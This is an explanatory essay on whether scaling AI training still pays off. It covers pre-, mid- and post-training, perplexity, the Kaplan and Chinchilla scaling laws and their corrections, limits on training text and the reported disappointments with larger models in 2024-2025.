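# Whether scaling up AI training still works: the evidence from pre-training, mid-training and post-training

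## The stages of training and four meanings of a ceiling

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since the late 2010s, developers have improved them mostly by scaling, which means training with more computing power and data, but they have also found better training methods. Whether scaling still works is disputed. On 10 November 2026, *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Stanford panel's five-yearly assessment of AI under a headline about scaling "running out of road". Twelve days later, the machine-learning author Raschka (2026) welcomed new figures from OpenAI as support for the view in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

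The two pieces contradict each other less than their headlines do. Raschka wrote about one measurement of one stage of training, while the panel wrote about the price and supply of training inputs.

### From raw text to a working model

Developers first cut text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and predicts one at a time. Pre-training, usually the largest stage, comes next. The model starts as a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, all set at random. The training program feeds in a passage from a web page, a book or a piece of code. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the program adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens.

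Engineers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and call the total for a run its training compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article from the AI news site Transformer, cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An ordinary laptop would take 30 million years to perform 10^27 FLOP, the training compute GPT-5 would have needed to keep up the growth of earlier GPT models.

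The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use because it only continues text. Given an exam question, it may well continue with another exam question. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats this stage as the source of a model's intelligence and nearly everything afterwards as "elicitation", ways of bringing out abilities that the base model already has. Pachocki grants that newer methods can blur the line between the stages.

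In mid-training, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller, selected mix of mathematics, code, worked reasoning and long documents. The resulting model still only continues text, but does so better for those kinds of text. The podcaster Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, instead applies the term to the practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. That is reinforcement learning, which belongs to post-training.

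Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, many of them written by paid experts. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Dwarkesh quotes, says billions of dollars go to people with doctorates and medical degrees for this kind of material. In learning from preferences, people or other models pick the better of two answers, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no example answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

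After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the amount of compute used per answer can vary. A model can reply immediately or first write out thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, and each token uses run-time compute. The model also usually works inside a harness, which is software that gives it files and tools and carries out its commands. According to Raschka, pre-training supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

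The division is less clear in practice than in theory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that more run-time compute, heavier reinforcement learning and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within the same few months, around the time when capabilities began to improve faster. Crediting the gain to any one of these changes therefore requires separating its effect from those of the others.

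### What the loss measures

The standard score for a base model is its loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and suppose a model gave the four words these (invented) probabilities, each time seeing only the words before:

| Token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
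| like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The last column adds up to 10.13, and dividing by four gives a loss of 2.53. Raising e to the power of minus 2.53 converts the loss back into a probability of about 0.08, which means the model typically gave the right token an 8 per cent chance. This is the geometric mean of the four probabilities, or the fourth root of their product. Perplexity is the inverse of this probability, about 12.6, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 or 13 equally likely tokens. If a better model raised "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.08 and changed nothing else, the loss would drop to 2.19 and the typical probability would rise to 11 per cent.

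OpenAI keeps a fixed set of code from its own codebase out of training. On this code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. The same conversion gives typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent per token.

This score cannot reach zero, because people follow "I really like" with "chocolate", "cats" or "you", and no model can always predict which. Part of the loss is therefore irreducible, and OpenAI does not know how large that part is for its own test set. The score also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text into tokens. If a different tokenizer made "really like" a single token with probability 0.02, the total would still be 10.13, but dividing by three would give a loss of 3.38 for the same prediction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI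 may not have corrected its figures for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Loss is also not the same as ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because the logarithm of a zero probability is unbounded, but could still be extremely capable. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capability without lowering perplexity at all. Loss measures the base model and leaves out most of what happens to it later.

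### Four claims under one name

People who say that training has "hit a ceiling" may mean that a scaling law no longer holds. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to training runs of different sizes, that predicts the loss from compute, model size or data. All the known laws already include diminishing returns, so Gwern, in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, wants to reserve the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than those laws predict. A disappointing model is not evidence of this kind of ceiling until someone compares its loss with the law's prediction for a model of its size.

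A scaling law can also hold perfectly and still be ruinously expensive to follow. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this complaint in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. He reads the graphs in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which are usually presented as good news, as evidence of very poor returns. He told 80,000 Hours that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 11 per cent of the remaining error.

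Halving the error may be the wrong unit of progress, even though the arithmetic is hard to dispute. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by less than a quarter between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, and OpenAI credits the later model with groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If small reductions in loss produce large gains in ability, each useful gain takes far fewer resources than halving the error. The resources needed can also fall over time. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, interprets the compute in the classical formulas as an abstract quantity of work, "logical compute", and argues that the practical burden depends on efficiency as well as on the exponent.

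A ceiling can also be a shortage, where developers would pay for more of something but cannot get it. The Stanford panel's warning is largely about shortage. In Constantin's account, scaling is running short of new, high-quality data, and compute for the largest models costs too much, though the compute problem is one of price. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the panel's takeaways, including that the frontier is moving towards reasoning and run-time compute as a result. In its takeaway on scaling, the panel does not claim that a scaling law has failed.

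Some shortages last longer than others. In Transformer's article on the missing big models, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 of the relevant chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. One such run would have occupied around half the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Building more data centres would relieve that shortage, but voters may block them. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. There is no similarly obvious way to relieve a shortage of good human writing.

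The last claim is about how far scaling can go, and it could be true even if the other three are false. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, holds that scaling language models will not by itself produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the field has left an "age of scaling" and returned to an age of research. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes both, and finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. These views are compatible, because scaling could keep improving models without ever producing human-level AI.

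Dwarkesh sharpens the argument about reach. Developers are spending heavily to build particular skills into their models, one piece of software at a time. He argues that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that if they are not, human-level generality is not close. He acknowledges that teaching a skill once in training may be cheaper than teaching it again for every customer, and he accepts this explanation for common tools such as browsers. However, developers can look for new methods without having given up on the current ones. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes the OpenAI chief executive's bet on an undiscovered architecture as a sign that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling. In the words Marcus quotes, Altman predicts a large further gain from a new architecture, which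 he could do while also thinking that the present one can still improve a lot.

### Ord's distinction

Ord distinguishes between the scaling laws, the yearly growth in the compute used to pre-train leading models, and the practical value of each tenfold increase in that compute. He thinks the scaling laws may well continue to hold without any deviation. The growth in compute has slowed from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold. He thinks the value of each tenfold increase has also fallen, possibly because developers had already trained on all the books and had only things like Reddit comments left to add. In early 2026, he estimated that pre-training's contribution to AI progress had roughly halved since before GPT-4.

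By scaling, Ord means adding more chips, and he counts cleverer pre-training at the same size as a different kind of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published series and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. This counts against the view that the slow years were a permanent condition. It does not refute Ord's claim about chips, because the series is plotted by date and OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute together. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training FLOP, which could separate the effect of compute from that of research.

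### The belief, and what would count against it

A common belief inside the laboratories is that no stage of training has hit a ceiling yet, and that more compute, more data and better methods still produce useful gains in pre-training, mid-training and post-training. The strongest version of this belief is that these gains will continue until models match or surpass people at practically all intellectual work, without a fundamentally new approach.

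Evidence from a single stage could refute the modest form. For pre-training, the clearest evidence would be a series of runs that used the same method and test text and differed only in size, in which the largest models were clearly worse than the fitted formula predicted. For mid-training, it would be selected text that no longer improved the finished model, however much developers added. For reinforcement learning, it would be success rates that stopped rising as compute grew, with many of the practice tasks still unsolved. A laboratory's use of less compute on one stage is much weaker evidence. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, and Transformer attributes this to researchers having found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

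A flattening loss curve would also be ambiguous on its own. OpenAI expects perplexity to improve more slowly as models approach the unknown floor, and expects each smaller improvement to bring a larger increase in intelligence. That may be right, but someone who believes in scaling could then count a slowdown as good news. The fair test is whether scores on hard tasks flatten along with the loss.

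The most direct recent support for the modest form comes from METR's study of AI research at Anthropic. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't verify this finding.

More kinds of evidence could count against the strong form than against the modest one. Even if every scaling law held, the strong form would be weakened if models kept improving at whatever developers trained them for but kept failing at work that nobody had prepared them for. A widening gap between test results and ordinary work would also weaken it. Naam claims in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such a gap has appeared inside OpenAI, where the length of real task that AI completes 80 per cent of the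 time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark had implied. If Naam is right, forecasts that put human-level AI very close are in doubt, but the modest form is not, since the task length was still growing.

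## How pre-training loss falls with model size and data

Most predictions of a base model's loss build on a 2020 OpenAI paper, whose graphs Ord reads as bad news, and a 2022 paper from Google's DeepMind. In both, loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. The papers recommend different ways to divide a compute budget between model size and data, and for a couple of years developers followed the 2020 recommendation, which was the worse of the two.

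### The first power laws

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss follows a power law in model size, data and compute, which means that multiplying any one of these by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by another fixed factor, as long as the other inputs are plentiful. Loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling of model size multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The exponent was −0.095 for tokens and −0.050 for compute. The shape of the network had little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

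The paper also recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much text. It concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla and the case for more data

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they set nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small can't represent all the patterns in the text, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text. At each budget, the loss therefore falls and then rises as model size increases, and the best size is the one with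 the lowest loss.

The best model size grew roughly with the square root of compute (the three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46), and so did the best number of training tokens. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore have about 3.2 times the parameters and train on 3.2 times the text. By this rule, a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

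DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as training Gopher, a model four times larger. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of model size and data, because DeepMind also changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and slightly changed the tokenizer and the mix of text.

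The third method produced the formula that people now usually mean by the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, the floor that even an ideal predictor could not get below.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.
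- A, B, α and β are constants, which researchers find by fitting the formula to completed runs.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations of compute, C, because each token needs roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and another four to work out how the parameters should change. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore train on fewer tokens. Loss is lowest when a slightly larger model would lower the size term by as much as the lost tokens would raise the data term. The best N is then proportional to C^(β/(α+β)), so it grows roughly as the square root of C when α and β are nearly equal.

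### Why the advice differed

Hoffmann's team suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for lowering it in every run, so short runs ended before the rate had come down, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

Two later papers found that this was at most a small part of the answer. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then changed the procedure one step at a time, using over 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on one of their two datasets. The exponent starts above the 2020 paper's 0.73 because that paper's figure was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size, the number of tokens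 processed per step.

| Procedure | Best N grows as C to the power of |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up at the start of training | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate on a schedule matched to each budget | 0.57 |
| Instead, tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no such schedule | 0.50 |

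Most of these errors affected small models and had little effect on large ones. Leaving out the last layer understated the compute by about 90 per cent for the smallest models and 10 per cent for the largest. The warm-up, when the learning rate climbs from near zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the entire ideal training run for some small models.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started with the Chinchilla formula, simulated models as small as those in the 2020 Kaplan paper, and left out the parameters of the embedding, the table that turns each token into numbers. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the Kaplan paper's misleading 0.73. They differ from Porian and colleagues on how much of the gap comes from the way parameters are counted, but both papers arrive at Chinchilla's exponent of one half.

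This history shows the risk of extrapolating from small training runs. The 2020 line fitted its data very well but was a poor guide to models a hundred times larger, because the small runs behind it had peculiarities that large runs lack.

### What the replication corrected

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the published constants in Chinchilla's formula did not fit a set of 240 of the original runs. They had recovered these runs from a chart, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The constants also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 and its other two methods for estimating the best ratio agreed with 20.

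One cause was that DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed this second mistake. The mistake also explained the paper's strangely narrow error range. A range that tight would have needed about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

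The corrected formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods, so the practical advice stays the same. The correction changed the numbers people use to predict loss, including its floor, which rose from 1.69 to 1.82.

### A worked example

Take a model of Chinchilla's size, then one with ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes 100 times the compute.

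| | Chinchilla's size | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Size term | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| Data term | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Loss above the floor | 0.1567 | 0.0690 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.886 |

The loss above the floor falls by 56 per cent, while the total loss falls by only 4.4 per cent. In terms of the earlier "chocolate" example, the typical probability that the model gives the right token rises from 13.9 to 15.2 per cent. No model could get it above 16.2 per cent on this text.

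The example also shows why model size and training data both have to grow. If the developer used the whole hundredfold increase to add parameters and kept the 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss above the floor would be 0.092. Even an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens could not get it below 0.075. If the developer used the whole increase to add text instead, the loss above the floor would be 0.095.

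### Diminishing returns are part of the law

The first hundredfold increase in compute removed 0.088 from the loss. A second would remove only 0.039, because each increase removes 56 per cent of the loss that scaling can still remove, and that amount shrinks each time. Kaplan and colleagues said in 2020 that power laws bring diminishing returns and that the trend must level off before the loss reaches zero.

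The law therefore predicts a slowdown of this size. A loss of, say, 1.93 instead of 1.886 for the larger model in the table would not fit the law.

The compute needed to halve the loss depends on whether you measure the total loss or only the part above the floor. Ord's figure of a million times the compute for each halving of the error matches the 2020 exponent of 0.050, since 2^(1/0.050) is about a million. That exponent describes the total loss and assumes no floor. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the loss above the floor takes about 49 times the compute. Halving the total loss is impossible under that formula, because the floor already makes up 92 per cent of it.

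Distance from the floor may be the better measure. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text. This would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any model worse, so only the distance from the new floor would be informative. They thought even a small decrease in this distance might improve quality significantly.

The 2020 paper also suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance at about 10^12 parameters and 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, where its equations for compute and for data contradicted each other. Much of that contradiction came from the paper's poor split of compute between model size and data. If data grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute, a shortage of text soon keeps the loss from falling as fast as the compute law predicts. If data grows with the square root of compute, the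 2020 data law allows loss to fall as C^−0.048, which almost matches the compute law of C^−0.050, so the contradiction appears only at a much larger scale.

### How well anyone knows the curve

The general relationship between loss, model size and data has held up under repeated checks, but the precise numbers are much less certain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much the original Chinchilla results change under different analyses, and confirmed the compute-optimal advice. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, found that the choice of formula, training set-up and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers don't report those choices.

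The floor, for example, is extrapolated, since nobody has trained an ideal predictor. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, nearly half of the 0.069 gap between the floor and the larger model's predicted loss in the example. When they included five outlier runs they had previously excluded, their estimate of the floor rose to 1.89, slightly above that model's predicted loss. They also found that for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, the data were compatible with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

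Two papers examine where the formulas predict poorly. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted them to runs with the same ratio of text to parameters, then predicted runs with other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla formula explained 78 per cent of the variation in loss and the 2020 formula 50 per cent. *Skaling* (2026) tested a formula in which the effect of model size depends on the amount of data. When predicting larger models in one collection of runs, it had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error (0.47 against 1.48). For the most distant predictions in that test, the two formulas had nearly the same error (2.32 against 2.46).

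At many times the fitted scale, a loss slightly above or below the curve is therefore weak evidence for or against a ceiling. Large, repeated misses would be stronger evidence.

### How much text there is

The Chinchilla law assumes that training text is not repeated. A second hundredfold increase in the worked example would need 140 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 130 trillion in Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages behind most public training sets.

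In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated when a shortage of text will constrain training. They multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the average amount of text on a page. This gave about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that between 10 and 40 per cent of this text is good enough to train on, and that training on it several times can be as useful as having up to five times as much text. The result was an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

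The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens (Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion), and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest datasets would match the stock of available data most likely in 2028, and probably between 2026 and 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 50 times the 10^27 FLOP that GPT-5 would have needed to stay on the older growth trend.

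Developers could reach that point earlier or later. Many train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that moderate overtraining of this kind brings the date forward by a year. But Ord estimates that pre-training compute now grows less than threefold a year. Even at threefold growth, a developer who keeps to 20 tokens per parameter needs only about 1.7 times as much text each year, so the same stock would last until about 2030 or 2031.

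Either way, the supply of text will not keep up with training compute. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the web's text as growing roughly linearly and training compute as growing exponentially, with severe shortages already in mathematics, medicine, good code and languages other than English. Paying people to write more won't close the gap. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Training on private messages and social media posts would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would seriously compromise privacy.

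### Reading the same text again

The easiest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text several times. Each full pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much a second, fourth or fortieth epoch helps. In one comparison, a model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than a model trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

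They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass. R* is a constant, about 15 in their experiments, that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. Putting numbers in shows where repetition stops helping:

| Passes over the text | Value, in passes over fresh text |
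|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. After about 16 passes, each further pass adds less than 40 per cent of what the same amount of fresh text would, and no amount of repetition helps more than having 16 times the original text. The formula overestimates the benefit of extreme repetition. In some runs of 44 passes, the loss began to rise midway through training, which the formula does not account for. The formula also assumes similar diminishing returns from adding parameters to models that are very large for their supply of text, so a developer who is short of text does better to increase passes somewhat faster than parameters.

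Some earlier research had found that repeating training text harms models. According to *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), the early studies repeated a small fraction of the text many times inside a larger dataset, while the later ones repeated the whole dataset. The two findings are compatible, so a developer who wants more from a small set of excellent documents has to watch for harm from repeating them too often. Whether to repeat good text or use new text of lower quality depends on how much compute the developer has, according to research summarised in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026).

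The 400 trillion tokens in the forecast for 2028 already include repetition, so a later date would require methods that get more out of each token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested such methods on the assumption that data was fixed and compute was unlimited. It combined several passes over the data with larger models, stronger regularization (techniques that discourage memorising) and ensembling, in which several separately trained models pool their predictions. Extrapolated to unlimited compute, the combination matched the baseline with 5.17 times less text. A single model, eight times smaller than the ensemble and trained to imitate it, kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's benefit.

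If a fivefold saving held at full scale, it would equal about two years of dataset growth at 2.4-fold a year. But the experiment used only 200 million tokens, and Chinchilla was trained on 7,000 times as many. The researchers' scaling laws predict that the gain persists with more text, but after the experience of 2020, that prediction needs to be tested at a larger scale.

### Text written by models

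Synthetic data, text that a model writes for other models to learn from, has no obvious limit in quantity. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But training on such text may not teach a model anything new.

Synthetic data can clearly help when a program can check it. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples, and its AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. In both cases, the rules separate good examples from bad ones, so the training material contains information that the model did not start with. Synthetic data has also had some success with ordinary prose. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* cites models trained on synthetic text of "textbook quality" and 2024 work by Maini and colleagues that rephrased web pages as an alternative to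 repeating them.

The main objection to training on synthetic data is model collapse. A model's output contains slightly fewer of the rare words, facts and styles found in its training text. A second model trained on this output produces fewer still. After several rounds, the text becomes uniform and unrealistic. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which this happened, and other experiments in which synthetic data gave shrinking or even negative returns.

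These results are strong evidence against repeatedly training models on their own unchecked output. They are much weaker evidence against careful use of synthetic text, since several of the studies that Villalobos and colleagues review found that mixing in human text or making the synthetic text more varied reduces the problem. In 2024 they called the overall evidence mixed and thought it unclear whether the success in mathematics and programming would carry over to subjects where answers can't be checked automatically. They still ranked synthetic data among the most promising ways around the data shortage, which they expected developers to overcome. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10 per cent.

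The shortage of human text is real and close. It threatens the cheapest way to follow the Chinchilla law, which is to keep adding free text that the model hasn't already seen.

### What lower loss leaves open

The law predicts how well a model will guess the next token in text fairly similar to its training text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and also tested them on books and Wikipedia. The loss on those texts differed from the loss on web pages by a roughly constant amount and improved in step with it. However, the floor of 1.82 for DeepMind's text can't be compared with the losses below 1 that OpenAI published for its own code, because both the text and the tokenizer are different.

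The formula predicts a model's loss, which doesn't directly measure how useful the model is. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would keep leading to better performance on tasks, and warned that a smooth loss curve could hide abrupt changes in ability. Chinchilla was an encouraging first case. It scored higher than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but lower on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

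Chinchilla's lower loss did not make its output less toxic than Gopher's. A model that gets better at predicting web text also gets better at predicting the insults in it. When Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla and scored them for toxicity, the average was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher.

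## What the largest base models have shown since 2024

The leading laboratories rarely publish scaling experiments on their largest models, so the public evidence consists of leaks to the press, product launches, remarks by staff and, since November 2026, a series of loss figures from OpenAI. The leaks came first and suggested that progress had stalled.

### The reports of late 2024

In late 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told several publications that their next models were falling short of expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes their claims. OpenAI's new model, code-named Orion, had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was improving more slowly than planned, despite more data and computing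 power. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, which performed worse than staff had expected for its size and cost.

Good unused web text was getting harder to find, and synthetic text had disappointed both Google and OpenAI. According to anonymous employees, training Orion on synthetic text had made it too similar to OpenAI's earlier models.

The industry's leaders disagreed in public. Altman said there was no wall. Amodei saw no sign of levelling off, but said that progress could stop at any time and that he wondered about it with every new model. Sutskever, who by then ran the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, said that scaling the right thing was what mattered now. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he predicted that pre-training in its familiar form would end, because compute keeps growing but the data from the one internet we have does not.

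None of the leaks included a comparison between a model's loss and the loss that a scaling law predicted for it. The claim about Orion is close to what the Chinchilla formula predicts. Suppose the formula's size and data terms are equal at the end of a run. After a quarter of the text, the size term is already at its final value, but the data term is 4^0.366, or 1.66, times its final value. The rest of the run then lowers the loss above the floor by about 25 per cent. Earlier GPT generations were about a hundred times apart in scale, and a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss above the floor by 56 per cent. A model that matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its run should therefore have finished well under half a generation ahead.

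The calculation is rough. It leaves out the extra gain from lowering the learning rate late in a run, and the employees may have meant test scores rather than loss. The comparison with GPT-3 was also harsh. GPT-3 was trained on far too little text for its size, so its successor could improve by correcting that mistake as well as by growing, and Orion could not repeat the gain from that correction.

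### GPT-4.5 and its successor

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI itself considered the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as a disaster. Epoch estimated that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT generation to use less than its predecessor.

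xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had meanwhile pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model at the time. Evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result" while its rivals worked on better algorithms.

In early 2026, Ord cited Epoch estimates that OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice the total training compute of GPT-4, then almost three years old. OpenAI had built one model, GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's compute, but soon withdrew it.

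### Why the bigger models disappointed

The simplest explanation is that scaling up had stopped producing returns, and on this view GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 were evidence of this. Ord's milder version is that only the practical value of each tenfold increase has dropped. If that is right, GPT-4.5's loss should have fallen as predicted, but users should have noticed little improvement.

Another explanation is that the increase in compute was too small. A tenfold increase is half of a hundredfold one on the relevant logarithmic scale, and by the Chinchilla formula it removes about 34 per cent of the loss above the floor. You calculates that a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for months, far more than he thinks OpenAI had. By one estimate, 44 per cent of the company's compute went to serving customers. Splitting a run across several sites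 would have made more chips available, but training across distant data centres is less efficient.

Large models are also expensive to run after training. A model that uses ten times as many parameters costs about ten times as much per answer. The parameters also have to fit in the memory of a group of chips linked closely enough to work as one machine. Nesov argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that this holds OpenAI back more than its rivals, because Google's Ironwood chips let Google and Anthropic offer very large models to all their users in 2026 and 2027. He expects OpenAI to catch up only when data centres have installed enough of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems, in late 2028 or 2029.

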